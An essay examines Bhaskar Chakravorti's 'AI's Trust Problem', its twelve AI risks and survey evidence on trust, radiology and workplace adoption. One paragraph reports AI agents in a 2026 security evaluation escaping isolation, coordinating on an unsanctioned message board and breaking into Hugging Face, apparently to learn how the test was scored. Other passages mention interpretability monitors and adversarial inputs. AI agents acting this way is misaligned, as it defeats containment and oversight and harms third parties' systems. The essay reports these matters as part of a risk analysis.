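# Bhaskar Chakravorti's "AI's Trust Problem": the argument, the twelve risks and the evidence on adoption

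## What does "AI's Trust Problem" argue?

In *AI's Trust Problem*, published by Harvard Business Review on 3 May 2024, the economist Bhaskar Chakravorti lists twelve risks that make people sceptical of artificial intelligence (AI) and argues that this scepticism slows the technology's spread. The magazine's readers are mostly managers, who decide whether an organisation buys AI and how to use it. The following account of the article relies on three texts: the magazine's own summary, posted on the site of Chakravorti's research centre; the opening passage, as quoted by the librarian Gary Price (2024) in *Harvard Business Review Article*, a post on the news site infoDOCKET; and one reader's notes on the whole article, eDiscovery Today's *Twelve AI Risks That Are Causing Trust Issues* (2024).

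Chakravorti came to the subject from economic theory. According to his Fletcher School biography, *Bhaskar Chakravorti*, he earned a doctorate in economics at the University of Rochester, worked as a game theorist at Bellcore, a research company that grew out of Bell Labs, and later became a partner at the consultancy McKinsey. He is now dean of global business at the Fletcher School, Tufts University's graduate school of international affairs. He also chairs Digital Planet, a research centre on the digital economy. He set it up soon after arriving at Tufts in 2011, according to Tufts Now's *How Digital Payments, AI, and Other Tech Are Transforming Lives* (2024).

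Digital Planet was measuring trust in digital services well before the article on AI. Chakravorti, Chaturvedi and colleagues (2020), in *Digital in the Time of COVID*, scored 42 economies on the safeguards around digital services, the ease of using them, people's stated attitudes and people's actual behaviour. They warned that attitudes and behaviour need not match, and their scores support this. The United States ranked third on behaviour and 37th on attitudes, while the Netherlands ranked 38th on behaviour and first on attitudes. Across all 42 economies, the two rankings have a correlation of about −0.48, calculated from the published tables, so people tended to use digital services less in economies where they professed more trust. National averages are weak evidence about individuals, and countries differ in age, income and payment habits. Still, the result is a problem for any argument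 that infers whether people will use a technology from how they feel about it. In *It is time to close the digital trust gap* (2023), an essay for the payments company Mastercard, Chakravorti acknowledged that people's words about trust and their conduct differ, and described users as weighing need and convenience against distrust. He nevertheless maintained that a lack of trust was holding back AI in healthcare and self-driving cars.

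### The argument, step by step

The article covers two kinds of AI. Predictive machine learning uses past cases to estimate something about a new one, such as how likely a defendant is to reoffend. It returns a score or label that people can often check later against what happened. Generative AI produces new text, images or code on request, and there may be no single right output to check it against. eDiscovery Today's comments mention COMPAS, a predictive system that scores offenders, and ChatGPT, a generative chatbot.

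Chakravorti starts with the gap between what humans can do and what AI can do, which developers already try to close by demonstrating better performance. He then adds a second gap, the AI trust gap, which closes when a person is willing to give a machine a job that would otherwise have gone to a qualified human. Asking a chatbot for a dinner recipe doesn't meet that condition, because the person would not otherwise have given the job to a cook.

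He then describes the gap as the sum of AI's persistent risks, both real and perceived, and some risks matter more in one application than in another. People can reduce these risks, but he does not expect them to disappear. The twelve risks are disinformation, safety and security, the black box problem (the difficulty of seeing how a system reached its output), ethical concerns, bias, instability, hallucinations in large language models (false statements presented as fact), unknown unknowns, job loss and social inequalities, environmental impact, industry concentration, and state overreach.

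Chakravorti picked these risks because they are among those that consumers and businesses cite most often. For consumers, he refers to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, in words that match the title of its blog post *Consumers Are Voicing Concerns About AI* (2023). The agency had collected complaints from the public but, as Inside Privacy's *FTC Publishes Blog Post Summarizing Consumer Concerns with AI Systems* notes, had not investigated whether they matched what AI systems do. The list therefore records people's worries. It can explain scepticism, since people only have to believe in a risk to be sceptical, but a risk's inclusion is not evidence that it is large.

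Chakravorti argues that together the risks make the public sceptical and businesses concerned, which deters adoption. His example is radiologists who hesitate to use AI systems whose workings they cannot see. Because similar problems occur across industries, he expects the trust gap to be permanent, even as people get better at reducing the risks.

Chakravorti writes that the trust gap ought to have "equal, if not higher, priority" when people think about AI tools. This is a claim about where attention should go, and he doesn't say in the opening passage that trust limits adoption more than capability does. The claim could hold even if poor performance kept more people away from AI than distrust did, provided that far fewer people were working on distrust, and he does call the trust gap "under-appreciated". Two sentences later he makes a firmer claim, that investment in analysing the trust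 gap is essential if AI is to spread widely. Wide adoption without that investment would be evidence against this second claim.

### What a sum of risks leaves out

The two descriptions of the gap fit together badly. On the first, a person is willing to hand over a job or is not. On the second, the gap is a quantity. Suppose that each risk has a size *r* and, in a given application, a weight *w* (the notation is not Chakravorti's). The gap for that application is then

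G = w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + … + w₁₂r₁₂

We need a threshold to turn G into a yes or a no. The obvious one is B, the benefit the person expects, so they hand over the job when G is smaller than B. The sum of risks leaves out B, but the 2023 essay included it by describing a trade between convenience and distrust.

People seem to weigh AI's benefits heavily. In *Mapping Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence*, Brauner, Glawe and colleagues (2024) asked 1,100 people in Germany to rate 71 statements about what AI might do within ten years. Perceived benefit predicted overall value more strongly than perceived risk did (standardised coefficients of 0.67 for benefit and −0.49 for risk). *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public* (2024) reports that benefit was the stronger predictor for both experts and laypeople, and that experts gave risk less weight than laypeople did.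 These are opinions about scenarios, some of them far-fetched, so they don't show whether people would use AI products.

Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues (2026), in *What to Delegate, What to Preserve*, came closer to measuring the decision itself. They asked 289 US adults how much of various tasks they would hand to an AI agent, a system that acts on its own to reach a user's goal. On five-point scales, one more point of trust in the agent went with 0.47 points more delegation, while one more point of expected financial savings went with only 0.07, holding trust constant. Expected savings therefore mattered separately, but much less than trust, which is consistent with Chakravorti's emphasis on trust. Worry about privacy made no independent difference, though it may work through trust, which the model already includes.

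Several of the twelve risks also fall mostly on people other than the person deciding whether to use AI. A manager may dislike data centres' electricity use or the power of a few large firms and still give the job to a machine, because one refusal would change neither. Chakravorti told Tufts Now that he would not board a plane if experts gave it a 5% chance of crashing. But declining to use a chatbot, unlike staying off a plane, does not protect anyone from an AI catastrophe. Such risks can worsen public opinion of AI and influence voters without changing most decisions about whether to delegate work to it.

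### How belief and capability interact

An invented example, not one of Chakravorti's, shows how risk, benefit and belief affect the decision to delegate a task to AI. If AI saves a user $20 on a task and an error costs $500, delegating is worthwhile when the error rate is below 4% (20/500). At an actual rate of 2%, the expected loss is $10, so the user would gain by delegating. But a user who believes the rate is 5% expects to lose $25, more than the $20 saved, and refuses.

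| True error rate | Rate the user believes | Decision | Average result per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 2% | Delegates | Gains $10 |
| 2% | 5% | Refuses | Misses a gain of $10 |
| 6% | 6% | Refuses | Avoids a loss of $10 |
| 6% | 2% | Delegates | Loses $10 |

Perception alone can therefore stop people from using a useful system. It can also lead them to use one that leaves them worse off, as when a user closes the trust gap by believing the figure is 2% when it is actually 6%.

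Better capability can also unblock use. If developers cut the true rate from 6% to 2% and the user's belief follows, a user who had refused to delegate will now do so, even if nobody has worked on trust. The two gaps are therefore not independent. Judgements of competence also seem to be part of trust. *What Shapes User Trust in ChatGPT?* (2025) reports that perceived expertise and perceived risk were the strongest predictors of university students' trust in the chatbot.

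How closely the gaps move together depends on how quickly people's beliefs follow performance. Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026), in *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*, gave 240 people a simulated assistant that was right 30% of the time at grammar, 60% at travel planning and 90% at questions about images. People delegated more when they believed the assistant was more accurate. After each success or failure, they revised their beliefs in the right direction, but only about half as much as Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability, prescribes. Beliefs also carried over between unrelated tasks. An estimate of the assistant's accuracy that was ten points higher at the end of one task was associated with an estimate about three points higher at the start of the next.

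In the $20 example, suppose the user holds the 5% belief as firmly as if they had seen five errors in 100 tasks, and then watches the system err at its true rate of 2%. Someone who followed Bayes' rule would reach the break-even belief of 4% after 50 more tasks (six errors in 150). Someone who took steps half that size would need about 125 more tasks. A user who refuses to delegate may never see those tasks, in which case nothing corrects the mistaken belief.

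*Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (Anthis, Cha and colleagues, 2026) found that willingness to use an AI tool responded to its performance in a similarly weak way when real money was involved. The 577 participants watched the tool attempt ten diagrams and make one, three or five errors. They then bid to use it on new diagrams, each worth $0.50 if the tool succeeded. Average bids were $0.27, $0.24 and $0.21, respectively. For a bidder who expects the same record to continue and does not mind risk, a tool that succeeds nine times in ten is worth $0.45, and one that succeeds half the time is worth $0.25. The tool's value therefore fell by 20 cents, while the average bid fell by only five or six cents. Participants had to write their own instructions, so some of their caution may have been doubt about themselves.

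### In what sense the gap could be permanent

If the trust gap is a sum of risks, it must be permanent, because no risk reaches zero. But the gap could close if it is a matter of people's willingness to rely on AI, since people can accept a risk that still exists. Users rely on calculators without hesitation, as Anthis and colleagues point out, even though arithmetic was once a job for trained clerks.

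Willingness also varies a lot by task. On a scale from 0 (none of the task) to 4 (all of it), Wheeler and colleagues found averages of 2.40 for travel and 1.51 for mental health and emotional support. Respondents wanted to hand over the entire task in 15% of cases and none of it in 16%. Many preferred something in between, such as an agent that finds appointment times but asks before confirming one. The survey also comes close to measuring Chakravorti's gap directly, with average trust at 3.02 out of 5 for an AI agent and 3.41 for a human worker. All the respondents had used AI before and most viewed it favourably, so the gap is probably wider among the general public.

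On the most charitable reading, "permanent" describes the trust gap across all jobs, just as a country always has some unemployment even though individuals keep finding work. People hand one job after another to machines, but growing capability makes machines candidates for new and riskier jobs, which people hesitate to hand over. The gap can therefore close for individual tasks while some gap always remains.

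Chakravorti's earlier remarks suggest another reading. In an interview with Chris Harrall (2023), *The critical case for policy that instills digital trust*, he said that the digital trust gap would probably never close completely, and compared it to driving. Every route carries some risk of an accident, but safety equipment, traffic laws and driver training have reduced that risk so far that people rarely think about it. On this view, the need for safeguards is permanent. The comparison weakens the 2024 argument, however, because the risk of accidents does not stop most people from driving. A trust gap that is permanent only in this sense need not keep adoption low.

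## Do the twelve risks still persist?

None of the twelve risks has disappeared since May 2024, but some have eased and others have worsened. Developers have made some faults in AI output rarer. But AI agents have broken into a real company's systems, and AI has probably taken a larger share of data centres' power than the article predicted.

### Reliability of output

Disinformation is false content spread to deceive. eDiscovery Today quotes the article's remark that AI tools have "supercharged" it. *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads...* (Nieman Lab, November 2026) cites a count by the journalism institute Poynter that put this spending in the US midterm elections at over 3,000 times the 2024 level. That implies only about $60,000 in 2024, so the multiple mostly reflects how new the practice was. Not all the ads were deceptive. *Political campaigns have poured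 $137 million on AI-made ads...* (Fortune, October 2026) describes uses ranging from stand-ins for stock footage to a fabricated monologue by a Texas Senate candidate. But the Wesleyan Media Project had found 220 videos made at least partly with AI by 11 October, and more than 70% of them did not disclose the use of AI. AI-made political content has become common and mostly unlabelled, though none of these figures measures how many voters it misled.

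Hallucinations are also false, but nobody has to intend them. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, OpenAI (2025) compared two of its small models on SimpleQA, a test of short, deliberately difficult factual questions. The older model, o4-mini, answered almost everything and got 75% of the questions wrong. The newer one, GPT-5-thinking-mini, declined to answer 52% and got 26% wrong. The share of correct answers was nearly the same (24% and 22%), so the improvement came from guessing less. Most tests encourage guessing, because a wrong answer scores no lower than a blank and a guess sometimes earns a point. If a wrong answer lost three points and a right one earned one, guessing would raise the expected score only when the model was more than 75% likely to be right. Both models are now over a year old, and a test designed to be hard overstates the error rate in everyday use.

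Invented court cases have also continued to appear in legal filings. In *Mata v. Avianca*, the 2023 case that eDiscovery Today mentions, New York lawyers filed a brief citing decisions that ChatGPT had made up. By November 2025, the legal researcher Damien Charlotin had listed more than 500 cases involving such material in his public database, *AI Hallucination Cases*. The count can rise even as models improve, because more lawyers use them every year. Still, professionals whose job includes checking citations continue to miss a well-known fault.

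An AI system is biased when it systematically treats groups of people differently even though they do not differ in any relevant way. In *Measuring Gender and Racial Biases in Large Language Models* (2025), An, Huang and colleagues had five models score about 361,000 CVs with randomly varied details. The models gave women higher scores than similarly qualified men but gave Black men lower ones, so an employer who checked only for discrimination against women would have missed both effects. The differences could change a candidate's chance of being hired by roughly one to three percentage points.

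An unstable system changes its output drastically when its input changes slightly. eDiscovery Today gives the example of a self-driving car that fails to stop because something small obstructs the stop sign. Language models that reason step by step have a similar weakness. Rajeev, Ramamurthy and colleagues (2025), in *Cats Confuse Reasoning LLM*, added an irrelevant sentence about how much cats sleep to mathematics problems, and this more than doubled the chance of a wrong answer. They had searched for phrases that would cause errors, so the result is weak evidence of how often ordinary users run into the problem. The weakness matters more when someone has a reason to look for such phrases, for example to get a fraudulent claim past an automated check.

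### Opacity and control

The safety and security risk covers serious harm from AI systems that people misuse, attackers subvert or developers fail to control. According to eDiscovery Today, the article's section on this risk opens with a survey in which between 37.8% and 51.4% of AI experts gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as human extinction. The figures match their source, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, for which Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) surveyed 2,778 researchers in autumn 2023, about 15% of those they contacted.

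The range comes from four differently worded questions and is not a margin of error. The lowest share comes from a question about "extremely bad" long-run outcomes, with extinction as the example. The other three asked about extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" of humanity, which people could survive. The median answer was 10% to the question about such an outcome arising from human inability to control AI, and 5% to each of the others. Loss of control is only one way AI could cause such an outcome, so it cannot be more likely than all the ways combined. Yet the mean answer was 19.4% to the question about loss of control and 16.2% to the question that covered every way. Different researchers answered the two questions, but with groups of 661 and 1,321 people, the gap is too large to be explained by chance. Wording evidently affected the answers, so the percentages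 are better evidence of widespread concern than of the size of the risk.

O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026), in *What are AI researchers worried about?*, criticise the 2023 survey for treating researchers as forecasters. In summer 2024, they asked AI researchers to name the one thing that worried them most, and 3% named existential risk. Their survey was larger, but its 4,260 usable responses came from nearly 100,000 invitations. The two results are compatible because a researcher can put the chance of extinction at 5% and still worry more about misinformation, which is already happening.

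Researchers' opinions may have changed since 2023, when 35% of Grace and colleagues' respondents preferred slower progress and 38% preferred faster. Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reports that more than half of the researchers in a newer survey favour slowing or stopping development of the most advanced AI. However, the two surveys may have reached different kinds of researchers.

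In July 2026 OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (August 2026), by the independent evaluator METR, found that about 1,200 agents that were meant to be isolated had communicated on an unsanctioned message board. About 700 of them joined the attack, apparently mainly to learn how the evaluation was scored. OpenAI then paused parts of its work on frontier models, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026). The break-in showed that a leading developer could not keep its own agents inside a test, though it was nowhere near an extinction event.

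Anthropic's interpretability team, which studies the inner workings of language models, has scaled back its ambitions for solving the black box problem. Jack Lindsey (December 2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, writes that a complete account of a model's mechanisms has proved difficult, but translating its internal activity into text is proving tractable. Anthropic already runs monitors based on such tools, though the team does not consider them reliable enough to be the main safeguard. Developers can now see more of what happens inside a model than they could in 2024. But monitoring by developers is little help to the radiologists in Chakravorti's example, who need a reason they can check for a particular diagnosis.

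Ethical concerns are harder to define, because they cover any wrong that developers or users of AI might do to people, even with a system that works as designed. eDiscovery Today comments that developers struggle to keep ethics prominent when there is so much money to be made. In *Pacing the Frontier*, a July 2026 statement, 1,171 employees of AI companies described a similar pressure. They wrote that competition discourages each company from slowing down alone, and asked the US government to support international tools for controlling the pace of AI development. The signatories chose to sign, so they may not represent their colleagues, but they include OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki.

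Unknown unknowns are hazards that nobody has thought to look for, so nobody can measure whether they have shrunk. Past surprises are the only guide. The agents' message board is a recent example, and developers can test for it now that METR has described it, but this doesn't show how many other hazards remain. Of the researchers whom Grace and colleagues surveyed, 69% thought it likely that some leading AI systems in 2043 would frequently behave in ways that surprise people.

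### Effects on society

The worry about job loss and social inequalities is that AI will replace workers and hurt some groups more than others. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (August 2026), in *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young...*, found that US employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19% below that of their peers. Banque de France (October 2026), in *Generative AI*, found that permanent hiring of young people in France had fallen more in exposed occupations since late 2022, with no discernible fall in total headcount. The two studies largely agree that AI has not caused a general loss of jobs and that any damage falls on people starting their careers. However, these occupations also differ from others in ways besides their exposure to AI. Technology companies, for instance, cut back on recruitment after hiring heavily during the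 pandemic.

Environmental impact includes the electricity, water and materials that AI consumes. eDiscovery Today repeats a forecast that AI's share of data centres' power use would reach 10% by 2025, but gives no source. That forecast was probably too low. In a commentary for the journal *Joule*, Alex de Vries-Gao (2025) estimated that AI already accounted for up to a fifth of data centres' power demand and could approach half by the end of 2025. De Vries-Gao based the estimate on how many AI chips manufacturers could produce, because technology companies publish little about their power use.

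A share of data centres' power is also a poor measure of environmental harm. In *Energy and AI*, the International Energy Agency (2025) estimated that data centres used about 1.5% of the world's electricity in 2024, so 10% of their power would have been only about 0.15% of the total. Their effect on the climate depends on their total electricity use and how utilities generate that electricity. The agency expected data centres' consumption to more than double by 2030.

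State overreach is a government's use of AI to monitor or control people beyond what their rights allow. The article's figure that at least 75 of 176 countries use AI surveillance comes from an index that Steven Feldstein compiled in 2019 for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a US think tank. Most of the index's sources date from 2017 to 2019, so the figure was about five years old when the article appeared. The index also counts countries that use AI surveillance whether or not they abuse it. The think tank's page on the index, *AI Global Surveillance Technology*, describes some of the uses as lawful, others as violations of human rights and many as somewhere in between. The article's other figure, that 51% of advanced democracies use such tools, therefore doesn't mean that half of them overreach.

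The figure is too low as a count of use. IPVM's *Critiquing Carnegie's AI Surveillance Paper* argues that AI video surveillance is far more widely available than the index indicates, and Feldstein (2022), in *The Global Struggle Over AI Surveillance*, says the technology is becoming more ubiquitous as its cost falls. The political danger is harder to measure. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports that the median expert on its panel expects about as many authoritarian states among the ten largest economies in 2040 as today. If AI progresses rapidly, though, the panel sees a roughly 25% chance that two of the group's eight democracies will turn authoritarian.

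Industry concentration is the dependence of many users on a few AI companies. In its notes, eDiscovery Today names Google, Meta and Microsoft, and comments that small firms struggle unless they align with a large one, as OpenAI did with Microsoft. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked experts about a broader risk than market share: the concentration of power in companies or governments that own or have access to powerful AI. They gave it an 18% chance of leading to catastrophe by 2030. One respondent pointed out that the organisations developing AI are often also the best placed to capture its benefits, which makes their lead hard to reverse by technical means.

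### How the list compares with an expert ranking

That survey, by the MIT FutureTech research group and the University of Queensland, is the closest thing to a ranking of the risks on Chakravorti's list. Between September and November 2025, its 272 experts from 37 countries took part in a three-round Delphi study, in which people answer anonymously, read one another's reasoning and can then revise their answers. For each risk in their own field, the experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic. Catastrophic meant, for example, more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses or global democratic collapse.

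The experts answered once on the assumption that nobody would add safeguards specific to AI, and once on the assumption that governments and organisations would adopt practical, cost-effective ones. These are the five risks with the highest expected severity:

| Risk in the survey | Mean severity (1–5) | Chance of catastrophe by 2030, no added safeguards | Same, with practical safeguards | Nearest item on the 2024 list |
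|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% | 12% | Safety and security |
| Competitive dynamics | 3.49 | 16.6% | 7% | None |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% | 12% | Safety and security |
| Power centralisation | 3.47 | 18.0% | 11% | Industry concentration |
| False information | 3.44 | 12.8% | 5–10% | Hallucinations |

Only 0.05 points separate the first risk from the fifth, so the order within the table means little. The experts also disagreed about priorities. When they each chose three top concerns from all 24 risks, the most popular choice, weapons and cyberattacks, appeared on only 27% of the lists. These results make Chakravorti's decision not to rank his risks easier to defend, but readers see environmental impact and human extinction side by side, with no indication of how likely or how bad either is.

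The percentages in Saeri and colleagues' survey are probably too high to take literally. In 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel about any AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage. The median expert gave this a 62% chance by 2050 and about a 25% chance by 2031. Saeri and colleagues' experts thought a catastrophe from dangerous capabilities alone was almost as likely by 2030 as the panel thought its event was by 2031, although their threshold was a million deaths. Part of the difference may come from political harms, which only Saeri and colleagues' definition includes. Saeri and colleagues also acknowledge that people who volunteer for a survey about AI risk may be more worried than their peers.

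Comparing the two scenarios is more useful, because a general tendency to exaggerate would affect both. In the experts' estimates, practical safeguards lowered the expected severity of every risk by 0.36 to 0.53 points, but the chance of catastrophe stayed above 5% for all 24. It stayed above 10% for dangerous capabilities, weapons and cyberattacks, environmental harm, inequality and unemployment, and power centralisation. These experts therefore share Chakravorti's view that people can reduce the risks but not eliminate them. But they may have had different safeguards in mind, and they did not assess whether any particular one would work.

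Some items on the 2024 list overlap. Bias is also an ethical concern, and a biased hiring system can worsen inequality. Any list will overlap to some extent, including the 24 categories that the experts rated, which come from *The AI Risk Repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2024). A model that helps someone make a biological weapon, for example, belongs under both dangerous capabilities and weapons. Overlap does little harm in a checklist, but Chakravorti sums the risks, so he would count the same worry twice.

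The list also combines technical faults, social effects and political choices, which need different remedies. Engineers can measure how often a model hallucinates and try to lower the rate, but if they halve it and people use AI four times as much, the number of errors still doubles. AI's effects on jobs and electricity use also depend on how much people use it, so they can grow as the technology improves. State overreach depends on what governments choose, and a more accurate facial recognition system may make it worse.

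The most important omission is competition between AI developers, which ranks among the top five in the table and gives companies a reason to release systems before they are safe. The use of personal data without consent also has no heading of its own, which is surprising in a list of what consumers and businesses cite most. O'Donovan and colleagues found that it was one of the three harms that AI researchers and the UK public both chose most often, along with disinformation and cybercrime.

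Overreliance is missing too. The experts ranked it only 20th for severity, but it came eighth among their top concerns. It is the reverse of the problem Chakravorti describes, because people trust AI more than its performance justifies, as the lawyers who filed invented cases did.

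## Is distrust what holds back the use of AI?

Distrust seems to discourage people from letting AI make important decisions, but it has not stopped them from using AI. In radiology, Chakravorti's own example, most UK departments now use AI, but radiologists still make the diagnoses.

### Radiologists and the black box

In the opening passage that Price quotes, Chakravorti links radiologists' hesitation to their need to see how an algorithm reaches its decisions, so that they can feel they are meeting their professional responsibilities. He calls the necessary transparency "still a long way off". Yet most departments in two recent surveys already use AI, which suggests that opacity is not the main obstacle. The Royal College of Radiologists' *AI underused where it could deliver significant productivity gains, says RCR* reports that 75% of UK departments used AI in 2025, up from 69% a year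 earlier. Every clinical director of radiology in the country answered. In the United States, Wintermark, Allen and colleagues (2026) found in *Current State of Artificial Intelligence Adoption and Implementation in Neuroradiology Departments* that 81% of the departments they surveyed used AI, mainly for strokes.

A department counts as a user even if only some of its staff rely on the software, and individual radiologists report less use. HealthExec's *Despite AI, burnout continues to dog radiologists* describes a 2025 survey in which 57% of 708 radiologists from 50 countries did not use AI routinely.

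Distrust is one of the things holding back the use of AI. When Nenow, Abdelrahman and colleagues (2026) surveyed breast radiologists for *Assessing Artificial Intelligence in Breast Imaging*, 71.5% named cost as a barrier to adoption, 63.3% named lack of trust and 62.0% named the difficulty of fitting AI into existing software. The respondents also complained of false alarms, particularly over surgical scars, so their distrust may come from the AI's errors rather than from not knowing how it reaches its results. Explaining those results would not make false alarms rarer.

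In *From resistance to reliance*, Chupetlovska, Georganta and colleagues (2026) came closer to separating the two by interviewing 18 radiologists at hospitals in Amsterdam and Zurich. All 18 said that saving time affected whether they would use a tool, and 17 cited accuracy. Only nine mentioned transparency, which included knowing who had built the system. Most did not expect to follow the technical details, and many compared AI with MRI or CT scanners, which they understand well enough to notice when something goes wrong. But all of them had worked with AI before, so the interviews would have missed anyone who avoids it entirely because of the black box problem.

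Other clinicians do care about explanations. In *Clinician Trust and Human Factors in AI-Enabled Clinical Decision Support*, 45 of 57 acute-care clinicians agreed that understanding how AI generates its output increases their trust. Local testing may also increase trust. *Radiologists’ Perspectives on AI Integration in Mammographic Breast Cancer Screening* reports that radiologists' confidence was highest, at 9.3 out of 10, when AI had been tested on local data. They have good reason to want such tests, because a tool's performance can drop by as much as 20 percentage points on scans from other hospitals, according to Mousa in *AI isn't replacing radiologists*. A radiologist who doubts an untested tool for that reason is responding to a gap in the tool's capability.

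### Liability, regulation and payment

Radiologists may also hesitate to use AI because its correct findings can be used against them when they are wrong. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes an experiment in which more than 1,300 members of the public judged invented malpractice cases. When a radiologist missed a brain bleed and the case didn't mention AI, 56% sided with the patient. The share was 50% if AI had also missed the bleed and nearly 75% if AI had found it. An accurate detector therefore creates evidence against any radiologist who wrongly overrules it, even if everyone can see how the detector works.

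In a second experiment, with 282 mock jurors, blame also depended on whether the radiologist had read the scan before seeing the AI's result. The radiologist again missed a bleed that AI had flagged. Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* reports that nearly 75% thought the radiologist had breached their duty of care when they read the scan only once, after seeing the AI's result. That fell to 53% when the radiologist read it both before and after. Both experiments measured how the public assigns blame, so they don't show how many radiologists avoid AI because they might be blamed.

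Even a radiologist who trusts AI completely can rarely let it make a diagnosis alone. Mousa explains that the US Food and Drug Administration holds autonomous tools to a much stricter standard than tools that assist a doctor. Makers of autonomous tools must show, for example, that the software will reject scans outside its competence. Many malpractice policies also exclude diagnoses that no physician has reviewed. Regulators and insurers say they worry that a single defect could harm thousands of patients. This could be called distrust, but it is a different problem from opacity.

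Payment has had a large effect on adoption before. In 2001 Medicare, the US public insurance programme mainly for people over 65, began to pay for an early form of AI that marked suspicious areas on mammograms. Radiologists earned an extra $7 per screening mammogram for using it, and by 2010 they used it on about 74% of mammograms, Mousa writes. Yet at seven clinics that had adopted the software, doctors ordered 20% more biopsies and found no more cancer than before. Early trials had been favourable, so radiologists may well have trusted the software, but the episode shows that payment can spread a tool widely even when it brings patients little benefit.

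Medicare pays less readily for newer tools. Morton reports in *Medicare pays about one-third of radiology SaaS AI claims* that radiologists submitted 53,586 claims for AI services in 2023, up from 1,507 in 2018, and that Medicare paid only 31.8% of them. Use grew quickly despite the refusals, although one heart test made up nine in ten of the paid claims over the period. In July 2026 the agency that runs Medicare proposed more consistent payment for such software, according to Reed Smith's *CMS proposes an interim payment policy for software as a medical service*.

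### Wide use with little trust

Surveys of the general public also find wide use combined with limited trust. Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues (2025) surveyed over 48,000 people in 47 countries between November 2024 and January 2025 for *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence*, a study by the University of Melbourne and the accounting firm KPMG. Of those surveyed, 66% said they intentionally used AI regularly for personal, work or study purposes (Melbourne Business School, *Key findings on public attitudes towards AI*), but only 46% were willing to trust AI systems (The New Times, *Global study reveals trust of AI remains critical challenge*).

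Of the respondents, 66% used AI regularly and 46% were willing to trust it, so at least 20% used it regularly without being willing to trust it. That is at least three in ten regular users. On a simple version of Chakravorti's claim, in which sceptics don't use AI, there should be almost no such users. However, the trust question was about AI systems in general, and a person can distrust those while relying on one familiar chatbot.

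A 2026 survey of large companies seems to point the other way. The software company WalkMe commissioned the survey, which covered 1,700 senior leaders and 2,050 office and hybrid workers in 14 countries. *White-collar workers are quietly rebelling against AI* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports in its headline that 80% of workers refuse to adopt AI. That figure combines 54% who had bypassed their company's AI tools in the past 30 days with 33% who had not used AI at all. WalkMe's *Enterprises Lose 51 Workdays Per Employee to Technology Friction Annually* (2026) specifies that the 54% had bypassed AI and done a task manually "at least once", which would include someone who used AI every day but skipped it for one email.

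WalkMe also found that at least 45% of workers had used AI tools without their employer's approval in the same 30 days. The 33% who had never used AI cannot be among them, so both the 45% and the 54% come from the remaining 67%. If people answered consistently, at least 32% of all workers (45 + 54 − 67), more than half of the supposed rebels, both bypassed AI and used unapproved AI within a month. Lichtenberg notes that the non-users had the least training and support, and that WalkMe's report describes them as people nobody has reached. They were also the most anxious about disruption, so fear may play some part. WalkMe sells software that helps employees use AI, so it has a commercial interest in finding that adoption is going badly.

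The latest US figures show that much AI use at work is occasional. In Gallup's *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* (November 2026), 53% of employees said they used AI at work at least a few times a year, and 16% said they used it daily. According to Census Bureau figures in Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (December 2026), a quarter of businesses use AI, but more than 60% of computing and publishing firms do. The share of businesses using AI can be well below the share of workers using it because most businesses are small.

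### Minor tasks and important decisions

A defender of Chakravorti can reply that these surveys measure the wrong kind of use. People may use AI constantly for small tasks that his trust gap doesn't cover, but still not give it important ones. The Behavioural Insights Team's *AI & Human Behaviour* similarly distinguishes shallow use, such as writing emails, from deep use, such as making core decisions.

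Some data support this reply. About two-thirds of the workers in WalkMe's survey had used AI, but only 9% trusted it for complex, business-critical decisions, compared with 61% of executives, who are further from the daily work. Doctors also seem to have started with supporting tasks. AuntMinnie's *Physicians mixed on patient use of AI to interpret radiology results* reports that more than 81% of US physicians used AI in 2026, up from 38% in 2023. The most common uses were summarising research and writing clinical notes.

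Radiology complicates the reply, because departments there have brought AI into important work first. In the Royal College's census, 58% of departments used AI to help identify features in scans, while only 11% used it to draft reports and 13% to schedule staff. But hospitals don't let AI make the decision, even on tasks where they want its help. In *Procurement and early deployment of artificial intelligence tools for chest diagnostics*, Ramsay, Crellin and colleagues describe a programme in England's National Health Service (NHS) in which staff had to finish their own reading before they looked at the AI's.

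Withholding that authority is a mistake only if AI would have used it well. Of the 91% of workers who don't trust AI with critical decisions, some may be underrating it and others may have judged it correctly, and we can't tell from a survey of trust which are which. The low bids in Anthis and colleagues' experiment suggest that some people do underrate AI.

### Other explanations for slow adoption

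AI's limited capability, rather than distrust, may be what holds back its use. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (November 2026) see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended ones. Much managerial and professional work is open-ended, so people may avoid using AI for it because AI performs worse on such tasks. But the three expect the pace of AI's effects to depend more on human and organisational change than on capability.

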